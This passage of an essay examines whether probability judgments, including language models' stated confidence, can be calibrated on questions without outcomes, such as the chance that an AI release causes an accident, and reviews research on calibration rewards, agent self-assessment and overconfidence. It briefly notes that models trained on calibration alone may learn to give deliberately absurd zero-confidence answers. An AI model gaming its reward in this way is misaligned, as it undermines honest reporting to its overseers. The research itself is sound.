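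The way people remember outcomes makes this worse. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments by William Estes in which people remembered how many times an event had happened, not the proportion of times it had happened. To turn a count into a probability, a person also has to keep track of the times the event did not happen, and people tend to ignore these, as when the manager remembers only the 17 good hires. Raising the stakes did not necessarily reduce extreme overconfidence in experiments.

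The software reviewer's case is slightly different, because her 2 percent estimate is accurate. Her mistake would be to treat that accuracy as support for her 30 percent estimate. If she had also passed updates that she rated at 5, 10 and 15 percent, she could see whether her estimates became less accurate as they rose, and cautiously extrapolate to 30 percent. She can't do this because she has no outcomes for updates rated between 2 and 30 percent.

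### The argument and its two conclusions

The case against trusting probabilities on questions without outcomes has three premises:

1. Judges become calibrated only by learning the outcomes of judgments of the same kind.
2. Some judgments bring no outcomes.
3. Calibration learned on other kinds of judgment does not carry over to these.

If all three are true, there is no reason to expect a judge to be calibrated on the questions without outcomes. The judge might still be right by luck, but that is unlikely because there are many more ways to be wrong about a probability than right. The argument also doesn't establish whether the judge's estimates are too high or too low. The reviewer's 30 percent could be ten times too high or half of what it should be, so lowering it, as one might for a judge known to exaggerate, could make it less accurate.

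A weaker conclusion is that nobody can show the judge is calibrated on these questions in the usual way, by comparing its judgments with outcomes. This conclusion requires only that the outcomes are missing.

Anyone who accepts the stronger of the two conclusions should give the judge's number little or no weight. Someone who accepts only the weaker one can still use the number, but needs another reason to believe it, such as a good theory or a good record on similar questions. The stronger conclusion is the disputed one, and its strength depends on its premises about learning and transfer.

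### Odds without a record

Calibration doesn't always require past outcomes of the same kind. Someone who has never rolled a die can say that the chance of a six is one in six and be calibrated from the first roll. They can work out the odds from the theory that the die has six similar faces and the throw favours none of them.

People have good reason to trust this theory, because other dice, coins and cards have behaved much the same way for centuries. A loaded die can look just like a fair one, and telling them apart takes some rolls or a balance test. The premise about learning should therefore allow for calibration that comes from a theory tested on other outcomes.

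Engineers rely on theory in this way when they estimate the risk of failures that nobody has seen. Suppose a pump fails on one day in 100, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together on one day in 10,000. If instead some of those failures come from a power cut that stops both pumps on one day in 1,000, they fail together on about 11 days in 10,000. Each pump's own record would look the same in both cases. A theory can take the place of a record, but its estimate may depend most on an assumption that nobody has tested, such as independence in this example.

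A theory that leaves some quantity unknown needs outcomes to fill it in. Dawid gives a standard case. Suppose each trial has the same unknown chance of failure, and the forecaster begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After r failures in n trials, the forecast for the next trial is

(r + 1) / (n + 2)

Before the space shuttle's first launch, this rule would have given a 1 in 2 chance of disaster. After 24 safe launches, it would have given 1 in 26, or about 4 percent. If the chance is constant, as the rule assumes, the forecasts approach the true chance as launches accumulate. But the first forecast comes entirely from the starting assumption, and a forecaster who never saw a launch would have no results with which to update it.

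A judge could be calibrated about a die without a record, by relying on the tested theory of dice. Nobody has a theory of accidents from AI releases that is nearly as good, so the die example gives no reason to think that a judge of those accidents would be calibrated without a record.

### Forecasters who see every outcome

Some theorems appear to guarantee calibration for almost any forecaster. Dawid proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability and sees each outcome in turn must be certain of being calibrated. The result also applies when a critic checks only some of the days, chosen by any rule that depends only on what the forecaster knew beforehand. For rain forecasts, the rule could pick every Tuesday, or every day that follows a dry day and has a forecast close to 30 percent. As long as the rule never stops picking days, the forecaster must be certain that the frequency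 of rain on those days will approach the average forecast.

The proof uses the forecaster's errors, where each error is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the forecast. A forecaster who believes the forecast expects this error to be zero on average, given everything they know beforehand. A rule that selects days without looking ahead therefore can't pick out days on which the forecaster expects the errors to lean one way, and the average error approaches zero in the long run. The rule can't be allowed to look ahead because a critic who saw the weather first could make a forecaster look miscalibrated by picking only the dry days.

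All of this is about what the forecaster must believe. In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. This person obeys the laws of probability and would have to be certain of being calibrated, but their forecasts would turn out wrong within days.

Dawid found his own result disturbing, because sensible people do doubt their calibration. A forecaster who notices that it rains on only 20 percent of the days given 30 percent would start saying 20. But the forecaster already knew about the earlier misses when arriving at 30, so this means assigning two probabilities to one event on the same information, which violates the laws of probability. Dawid thought forecasters should make the correction anyway, and treat their own probabilities like the output of a statistical program, changing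 or discarding them when they don't match what happens. He doubted that any set of beliefs could follow the laws of probability and also correct itself in every such case. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. So forecasters have to correct their probabilities against outcomes, which they can't do if they never see any.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, prove that a weather forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can get their actual calibration as close to perfect as they like, whatever the weather does. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, that can choose the weather to make the forecasts miscalibrated. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses, because Nature can make it rain whenever the rule gives a chance below 50 percent and keep it dry otherwise, which puts every forecast at least 50 points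 out.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short version of the proof:

1. Allow only the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, where k is a large whole number.
2. Imagine that Nature has to announce its strategy in advance, including any random choices it will make and their odds. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed forecast.
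3. Over enough days, it will rain about as often as each forecast implies, and the calibration part of the Brier score will on average be no more than 1/k.
4. The forecaster's loss is Nature's gain. In a finite game of this type, the minimax theorem implies that a player who can randomise does as well choosing first as choosing second. So some random strategy guarantees the forecaster the same low score with no announcement from Nature.

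This forecaster needs to know nothing about the weather, and stricter tests don't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of days and nearly always pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities. Someone with no knowledge can find a way to pass any of these tests with the same high probability. A one-day test shows why. It can rain after a perfect forecaster says 10 percent, so a test that nearly always passes perfect forecasters has to pass nearly everyone.

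A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a judge understands the subject, and it is this understanding that we would hope carries over to questions without outcomes. Judges who also discriminate well probably do understand something. Foster and Vohra's method can't help with the blocked software updates, because it sets each forecast using the outcomes of earlier ones. Even with full feedback, it guarantees only that after a long run, the past forecasts will match the outcomes. The theorems show that seeing every outcome can be enough for calibration, but not that it is necessary, and the example of the die shows that it isn't.

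### Whether one correction can serve everywhere

Most of the dispute is about whether calibration carries over from one kind of question to another. It could if overconfident people have an accurate sense of how sure they are and just use the scale badly, writing 90 percent when their level of certainty warrants 70. They could then learn the scale on any subject and use it on all the others. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) concluded that misuse of the scale could not fully explain overconfidence, because the gains from calibration training had failed to carry over to tasks that used the same scale with different content. They suggested that people also give too much weight to the reasons for an answer they have chosen and too little to the reasons against it.

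Correcting a judge's forecasts with a fixed rule can also make them mathematically inconsistent. Suppose a judge's 80 percent forecasts come true 60 percent of the time, and a developer decides to read every 80 as a 60. The judge divides tomorrow's possible temperatures into five bands and gives each a 20 percent chance. The chance that the temperature falls outside the first band is 80 percent, which the developer reads as 60, so the chance that it falls inside must be 40. The same correction raises each of the other bands to 40 percent, so the five chances add up to 200 percent.

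Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove the general result that if a judge's probabilities obey the laws of probability, and the corrected ones must too, then no correction that depends only on the stated number can change anything. A correction for one kind of event can still work. If a forecaster overestimates the chance of rain, one can lower an 80 percent chance of rain to 70 percent, raise the corresponding 20 percent chance of no rain to 30 percent, and leave other forecasts unchanged.

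People's probability estimates often violate the laws of probability, so a general correction might help, but Kadane and Fischhoff warn that it could also do harm because of the hard–easy effect. A developer who learned a correction on hard questions and applied it to easy ones would lower probabilities that were already too low. To choose the right correction, the developer would need to know how hard the new questions are for the judge, which is difficult to determine without outcomes.

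A judge's record on questions with outcomes is some evidence of how well calibrated the same judge is on questions without them. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, argues that people who are unsure of their own calibration should never regard any two events as independent. The height of the Eiffel Tower is unrelated to the freezing point of mercury, but if a judge turns out to be badly overconfident about the first, that is some reason to doubt the judge's estimate of the second. Likewise, a good record should count at least a little in the judge's favour. How much a record should count is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between language models and people, since the models train on far more kinds of question than any person meets.

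### Single events and the choice of comparison class

A sceptic might object that the whole argument misunderstands probability. A particular AI model is released only once, and the release either leads to a serious accident or doesn't. Neither result is a frequency of 5 percent. On this view, a forecast about the release has no calibration to check. Foster and Vohra accept that the ordinary definition of calibration is meaningless if no forecast is ever repeated.

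However, the events can all be different as long as the same forecast is repeated. Dawid made the same point about rain. We can check whether it rained on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance without saying what the "true" chance was on any one of those days or finding other days identical to it. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, even proposed using calibration to justify personal probabilities by frequencies.

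Pooling of this kind can show that forecasts of single events were miscalibrated, even though no one failure could prove a forecast of 70 percent wrong. Tetlock did this in his survey of political experts, and Foster and Vohra quote his summary of the forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65 percent chance to rosy scenarios, such as the Dow Jones index reaching 36,000, and 15 percent of them came true. Pessimists gave a 70 percent chance to bleak scenarios, and 12 percent of them came true.

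Pooling is less helpful to someone who has to decide about one event. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* considers a decision maker who knows little about an event and asks an expert for its probability. It suggests that the expert's calibration can't be usefully defined separately from the decision maker. This seems at least partly right, because the decision maker has to choose which of the expert's other forecasts to compare this one with.

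That choice can change the answer a lot. Suppose that 300 of the 900 updates the reviewer passed affected the payment system, and that these caused 15 of the 18 outages. Their failure rate was 5 percent, while the rate for the other 600 was 0.5 percent. Her 2 percent is accurate for all 900 together but wrong for both groups. A customer about to install a payment update should care about the 5 percent. But if we kept dividing the updates by author, size or day of the week, each would end up in a group of its own, with no frequency left to compare.

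A comparison class can also change without anyone noticing. In an example from Hogarth and colleagues, a local university lowers its admission standards, and a personnel manager keeps judging its graduates by what was true of earlier ones. Someone who judges each new AI model by how earlier models turned out could make the same mistake.

The argument from missing outcomes also depends on how judgments are grouped, because it is about judgments "of the same kind". If all software releases are of one kind, there are millions of outcomes to learn from. If only releases of models with a particular new capability count, there may be none. If every difference matters, even a forecast of tomorrow's rain has no precedent. A sensible test of whether two groups of questions belong together is whether a judge's errors on one predict its errors on the other. This test requires outcomes for both groups.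 Without them, people have to argue from resemblance, and that argument gets weaker as the differences grow. A developer given a model's estimate of a 5 percent chance of a serious accident can still ask which judgments with known outcomes resemble it most, and how large the model's errors were on those.

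## How language models become calibrated and how far it carries over

A language model gets far more feedback on its probabilities than any weather forecaster. Developers first train it to predict text. The model reads part of a document and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then checks which token actually comes next and adjusts the model to give that token a higher probability. The models tested in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had been trained on 850 billion tokens. This feedback has the same advantages as a rain forecaster's, because it comes immediately, similar cases recur constantly, and no prediction can change what the document says.

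The training program scores each prediction with the logarithmic rule, which is proper, so a model does best by assigning each token its true frequency. If a model assigns 70 percent to a continuation that follows 60 percent of the time, its average loss is 0.696, whereas assigning 60 percent would lower it to 0.673. The difference is small, but training adds up such differences over billions of predictions.

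### From tokens to answers

Calibration about tokens doesn't guarantee calibration about answers. A model asked for the capital of France can write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and each version has its own probability. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence in an answer by asking the same question many times and grouping the replies by meaning. If 70 percent of the replies mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70 percent.

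Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why a model trained only on text should be calibrated in this sense. Suppose that on the questions where 70 percent of a model's replies agree, the most common reply is right only 60 percent of the time. The model could lower its loss by moving some probability away from the most common reply on all such questions. If that correction is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it in training. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this type would lower its loss. The claim that models learn the easy corrections in training is an assumption, but it is plausible and has some theoretical support.

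The correction is easy only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. It can plausibly do this for a short reply, but much less so when it reasons for several paragraphs first, because the answer may depend on how the reasoning goes. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models, which have had only next-word training, when they answer in a word or a sentence. It does not predict the same for base models that reason at length, or for models with further training. This matched the results of tests on four families of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, in which only the base models giving short answers were reliably well calibrated.

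Kadavath and colleagues had found something similar in 2022. Their largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration clearly worse. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared two OpenAI models on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 96 percent, it was right 93 percent of the time. At a similar level of confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55 percent of the time. OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 became a standard reference for the claims that base models are calibrated about the next token and that later training erodes that calibration.

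Leading models now usually reason before they answer, which is where the theory gives the least reason to expect calibration. Users also often can't see token probabilities anymore, so they ask the model to state a percentage. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, notes that Anthropic does not provide token probabilities and that OpenAI turns them off for its reasoning models. Stated percentages used to be nearly worthless for telling right answers from wrong ones, but they have improved. Burleigh cites AUROCs of 0.513 for GPT-3 and 0.627 for GPT-4 in earlier research, and above 0.7 for several models from 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.857 in Burleigh's own test, on grading students' mathematics.

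### Training for right answers

After next-word training, developers train a model by reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's answers and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends on human approval, raters may well favor confident answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human approval looked miscalibrated, but that changing one number corrected most of the miscalibration on several tests. This number, the "temperature", spreads a model's probabilities out or bunches them together. The models' ordering of the options was evidently still informative.

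Reasoning models get much of their training on questions with checkable answers, where they earn one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A wrong guess scores the same as no answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect of this scoring and tested a remedy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to give the model reason to be uncertain. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and science.

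| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word training only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The middle row is almost exactly what a model would score if it gave 100 percent confidence to every answer. Such a model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.50, and its ECE equals its error rate. Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, and on the six other sets it did. On the trained task the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model got more questions right while its confidence stayed at the maximum.

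The model still retained some of the information. On the trained task, the average probability that the ordinarily trained model gave to its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, while its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. After similar training on mathematics, however, the token probabilities were also barely better than chance.

### Rewarding honest confidence

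The remedy is to score the stated confidence as well. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how sure it should be, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and sets y to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Written as a loss, where lower is better, the score is minus 1 for a right answer plus the squared gap between confidence and correctness:

loss = −y + (q − y)²

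Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. We can find the best confidence to state in four steps:

1. If the answer is right, the loss is −1 + (1 − q)². If it is wrong, the loss is q².
2. The average loss is therefore p[−1 + (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)q².
3. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves q² − 2pq.
4. This equals (q − p)² − p².

The model's stated confidence, q, affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. The model therefore does best to state p, the true chance that its answer is right. The loss is then −p², which is lowest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by giving a worse answer.

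Suppose a question has two candidate answers, one with a 60 percent chance of being right and the other with a 30 percent chance. Giving the more likely answer has an average loss of −0.36 at 60 percent confidence and −0.20 at 100 percent confidence. Giving the less likely answer at 30 percent confidence has an average loss of −0.09.

The point for a right answer does not affect the best confidence, but it removes an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. If the squared gap were the whole loss, an honest 60 percent answer would have an average loss of 0.24, while a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence would have none. Damani and colleagues warn that models trained for calibration alone may learn to give such absurd answers. If the logarithmic rule replaces the squared gap, the incentive returns even with the point included, because the 60 percent answer has an average loss of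 −0.6 + 0.673 = 0.073 and the absurd answer's loss is still zero.

Even the correct formula gives a model little incentive to attempt very hard questions. An answer with a 10 percent chance of being right has a loss of −0.01, barely better than the zero for a nonsense answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, where they used the same score to train a model to forecast news events. The model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40 percent of the time. They then added a second point for right answers, which changes the loss in the example to −0.11 without changing which confidence is best to state. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent.

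Calibration rewards reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.03 on the task Damani and colleagues trained on, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward itself. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model trained with calibration rewards had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

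The last row of the table also shows that the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones carried over to unfamiliar tasks much better than the accuracy of its confidence levels. Its AUROC was 0.69 on the trained task and 0.68 on the others, but its ECE was seven times as high on the others, at 0.21. That is about half what it was before this training, though Damani and colleagues describe the remaining error as often high. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers could add up to more than 100 percent.

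*ConfTuner* trains a model to be calibrated without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning it with a version of the Brier score. This doesn't require a target confidence for each answer but, like every method based on a proper scoring rule, it does require labels showing which answers are right.

### An agent's chances of finishing the job

Many models now work as agents, taking dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether they have succeeded. There may be several good actions at each step, so checking steps one by one doesn't help much. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had an agent state its confidence in eventual success with every action, and scored each statement against the outcome of the whole attempt. The main experiment used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores described in text. The training program already had the agent attempt each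 chore six times, so getting the outcomes required no extra attempts.

The most striking improvement is in ECE, which fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 in four versions of the training. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7 percent of all steps belonged to successful attempts, while the agent's average confidence before training was 47.5 percent. Always predicting 5.7 percent would give an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054, so over all steps they were at best slightly better than that constant prediction.

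The first three steps of each attempt provide better evidence, because the length of the attempt can't yet indicate that it will fail. On these steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. For the 10 percent of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent, compared with about 20 percent for all early steps. The agent completed about as many chores as before.

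An agent's confidence could predict success because it reflects how easy the chore is or how well the particular attempt is going. Hathidara separated the two by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same chore. Training made no detectable difference to how well confidence distinguished these attempts. The AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and none of the four versions met Hathidara's preset standard for success. The improvement was in telling easier chores from harder ones, and it appeared at the first step, when the agent had seen only the description of the chore and its surroundings.

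The training method probably explains this. When all six attempts at a chore fail, every step of every attempt gets the same label, and the training lowers the agent's confidence for that chore from the first step onwards. The agent gets many examples showing that a chore is hard and far fewer that contrast a good attempt with a bad one. The test of whether it could tell good attempts from bad ones was also weak, because at most 20 chores had both successes and failures, and each version of the training was run only once. When Hathidara repeated the training in TextWorld, a collection of text games, the agent did get better at telling attempts apart in the first few steps, but the advantage had disappeared by the end of the game. This is evidence that the method works in a second setting, but not that the calibration transfers, because the agent had trained in TextWorld too.

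This kind of confidence could help someone decide which jobs to give an agent, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether to step in once a job is in progress.

### When the training changes the ability

Training a model to judge its own ability may change that ability, a problem that rain forecasters don't have. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger model. To label the questions, they had each model try every question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if any attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three did.

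Fine-tuning models to produce the right label for each question sharply reduced their ability to solve the problems. Averaged over six models, the fine-tuned versions kept only 34 percent of their original performance in mathematics and 20 percent in science, probably because they learned to reply to everything with a bare label. During training, one model matched the original labels more closely as its ability to solve the problems collapsed, so a test against those labels would have made it look increasingly self-aware.

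Yang and colleagues avoided this mistake by having every trained model attempt the questions again and comparing its decisions with what it could now do. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for reaching the right decision after some reasoning, did best overall on that test and left problem-solving ability intact on average. On individual questions, only 4.5 percent of the labels changed, no more than would be expected from chance with five attempts. Models trained with gentler forms of fine-tuning also kept most of their ability but usually judged it less well.

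Another worry, raised by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, is that a model may learn only which questions are hard for models in general. Yang and colleagues compared two models' decisions with their own success on 722 programming problems and with the success of an unrelated model. The decisions followed each model's own success more closely. Their correlation with the model's own success was between 0.22 and 0.32 after controlling for the unrelated model's results, while their correlation with the unrelated model's success was below 0.10 after controlling for the model's own results. This is modest evidence that the models had learned something about themselves.

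The programming problems also tested transfer, because these models had trained only on mathematics or science. Before the training, both models chose to attempt every problem, consistent with the overconfidence untrained models generally show on coding tasks. Afterwards they declined between 8 and 17 percent. The quality of their decisions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 for the smaller model and from 0.41 to 0.63 for the larger. They still seem to have attempted too many problems. The smaller model, trained on mathematics, chose to attempt 83 percent of the problems, and a single attempt solved 58 percent. The comparison is rough, because training had taught the model to count a problem as solvable if one try in five would work.

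### From one kind of question to another

News forecasts look more like the questions that matter for AI safety than trivia or programming do, because nobody knows the answers when the forecast is made. Chandak and colleagues trained a model on such forecasts without waiting for new events, by asking it about events that happened after its knowledge ended. They used other models to turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 questions with short, known answers, usually the name of a person or a place. They also removed clues from the questions. More than 40 percent of the questions they had selected originally contained the answer, and a model trained on the unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting.

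The result was OpenForecaster8B, a version of the small open model Qwen3-8B. On 302 later questions from news sources it hadn't trained on, its forecasts scored better than those of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model many times its size. Training that rewarded only right answers had led to worse scores than always stating zero confidence. Calibration also improved on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects).

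This is the best evidence that calibration can carry over from one kind of question to another. People who practised on one kind of question in the laboratory often gained little on others, but here a model trained on politics and business news became better calibrated about science. However, both sets of questions had short, definite answers. It would be more surprising, and more useful, if calibration carried over to questions whose right answers are less clear.

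Burleigh's data include some questions of that kind. Three experts independently judged whether students' conversations with a chatbot met a grading criterion, and Burleigh treated the majority view as correct. The experts were unanimous on 1,887 decisions and split two to one on 213. None of the models had been trained for this task.

| Model | ECE, experts unanimous | ECE, experts split | AUROC, experts unanimous | AUROC, experts split |
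|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.051 | 0.209 | 0.876 | 0.620 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.066 | 0.374 | 0.720 | 0.512 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.778 | 0.595 |

Claude Haiku's ECE over all the decisions was 0.042, lower than in either group. That can happen only if errors in opposite directions cancel when the groups are combined. A school that looked only at the overall figure would overestimate how well calibrated the model is on the disputed cases, where the school probably most needs the confidence scores to be reliable.

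Expert mistakes may account for part of the higher error. Claude Haiku's average confidence on the split decisions was 83 percent. If the model was right 83 percent of the time, the expert majority was wrong 30 percent of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, the model would agree with the majority only about 63 percent of the time and would look overconfident by 20 points. So a perfectly calibrated model could have produced an ECE close to 0.209. Burleigh makes the same point in general terms, and we can't tell from the data how much of the error is the model's. Many judgments about whether an AI system behaved well will have the same problem, because experts disagree and no later event shows who was right.

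A model's success can also fail to carry over between questions that look closely related, such as questions in the same survey. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) gave models rows from 31 tables on subjects such as medicine, finance and social surveys. They hid one column at a time and asked the models to predict it from the others, which made 316 prediction tasks. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19 percent of the variation in AUROC for GPT-4o mini and 13 percent for a small Llama model. The rest of the variation was between columns of the same dataset.

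Some columns are harder to predict than others, so Ren and colleagues divided each AUROC by that of a conventional statistical model trained on the real answers. The share of variation lying between datasets then rose to 53 percent for GPT-4o mini. Models therefore do have something like expertise in a subject. But without outcomes, someone who wants to use the predictions can't tell whether the hidden column is one of the hard ones. The models' ratings of their own skill at a task were also comparatively unreliable, though the spread of their predictions gave some indication of it. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones may perform more evenly.

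### Beyond the known answers

In these 2026 tests, the furthest transfer of trained self-assessment was from mathematics and science to programming. The researchers could test this because a computer can check whether a program works. No such check exists for the harm an unreleased model would have done if its developer had released it, so researchers cannot test whether self-assessment transfers to questions of that kind.

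Next-word training doesn't fill this gap, although the training text includes a great deal about such questions. This training rewards a model for predicting the text of documents. Where most documents agree with the facts, as they do about the capital of France, that is nearly the same as predicting the facts. Where the facts are missing, documents contain opinions, which a model can predict well whether or not they are right. Reinforcement learning can't correct this without an outcome to put in place of y.

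Calibration can therefore carry over to new kinds of question. OpenForecaster and the calibration rewards show this for questions with answers, and the benefit probably extends to some questions without them. But the ability to tell which answers are more likely to be right seems to carry over better than the accuracy of the probabilities. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict which trivia questions it could answer. Its predictions still distinguished the mathematics, story-completion and programming questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Damani and colleagues' model showed the same pattern. A decision about release often depends on the probability itself, since a developer might accept a 1 percent chance of a serious accident and refuse a 10 percent chance.

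Ren and colleagues found that on some tasks nearly all of a model's probabilities were too high and on others nearly all were too low, even when the model ranked the cases well. This makes the level of the probabilities harder to correct than if models always erred in the same direction. A few dozen outcomes would usually be enough to show which way a model errs on a given task, but if a release never happens, there are no outcomes against which to check forecasts of the accidents it would have caused.

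## Judgments about what the model can do

A developer who asks whether a model can break into a bank's network might mean any of four things:

1. Will the model pass the hacking test that the developer has set up?
2. Could it pass with better elicitation, meaning better prompts, tools and training to bring out the most it can do?
3. Would its help let someone break in who otherwise couldn't?
4. Would a real attempt on a real bank succeed?

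Only the hacking test gives the sort of feedback that rain forecasters get. Each of the other questions fails some of the six conditions for learning calibration from outcomes.

| Question | Available feedback | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model pass this test? | A computer marks the result in seconds | None, if someone runs the test |
| Could it pass with better elicitation? | Someone may later find a method that works | No agreed event and no deadline; a final "no" never comes to light |
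| Would its help let a person do harm? | Trials on safer tasks, with and without the model | Results come late and there are few of them; nobody will run the harmful task itself |
| Would a real attempt succeed? | Rare incidents, some of them secret | Few cases; many attempts stay hidden; safeguards adopted because of the judgment change the result |

### Passing a test

Models are overconfident when they forecast their own results on coding tests, even though conditions there favor calibration, with thousands of similar tasks and marking that the forecast doesn't affect. Barkan and colleagues showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks and asked how likely they were to solve each one in a single attempt. Every model expected to solve more tasks than it did. Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models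 were generally no better at this than older ones. Overconfidence fell steadily with each more capable model only in the Claude family. The models' private reasoning was switched off, because otherwise they could have solved a short task before estimating their chances.

The contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure tested whether models learn from their own results. Each model received nine offers in a row. It could solve half of the tasks, so accepting or declining every offer would earn about nothing. The model saw the result of each contract it accepted, and its instructions were to treat failures as a sign of overconfidence. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profits stayed near zero. Sonnet did not get better at telling which tasks it could solve, so its gains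 came from declining more contracts.

After eight contracts, every model still put its chance of success on the ninth above 50 percent on average. That could be reasonable. For example, a model that started at 80 percent, with the confidence warranted by eight successes in ten earlier tasks, should estimate 67 percent after succeeding on four of eight contracts (12 successes in 18). To justify barely changing its estimate, a model would need much stronger prior evidence, which its record doesn't provide. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so they lost money because those probabilities were too high. If an overcautious model declined a contract, it would get no result to show that it could have done the work.

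Barkan and colleagues also followed ten models through 499 software repairs, each allowing up to 70 actions, and asked after every action how likely the repair was to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as a model got to know the problem. The Sonnet models gained confidence faster on repairs that they went on to complete than on those that they went on to fail. Their estimates therefore became better at separating successes from failures early on, but later became worse at it than they had been at the start. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than models that didn't.

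In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used harder repairs, which changed an average of 107 lines of code across four files. For each of 100 tasks, one copy of a model made the repair and other copies estimated its chance of success. One made its estimate beforehand, from the task and the existing code. Another reviewed the finished repair, and a third reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

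| Model | True success rate | Estimate before | Estimate after | After hunting for bugs | AUROC before / after / bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

Seeing the finished repair seems, if anything, to have made the judges worse at telling good repairs from bad ones. With only 100 tasks, the difference for any one model could easily be chance, but it was in the same direction for all three. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair draws attention away from what made the task hard. In one case, a judge asked before the attempt gave a 45 percent chance of success because the repair depended on knowing an exact setting in another program. The judge that saw the finished code thought the logic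 was sound and gave 82 percent, but the repair failed.

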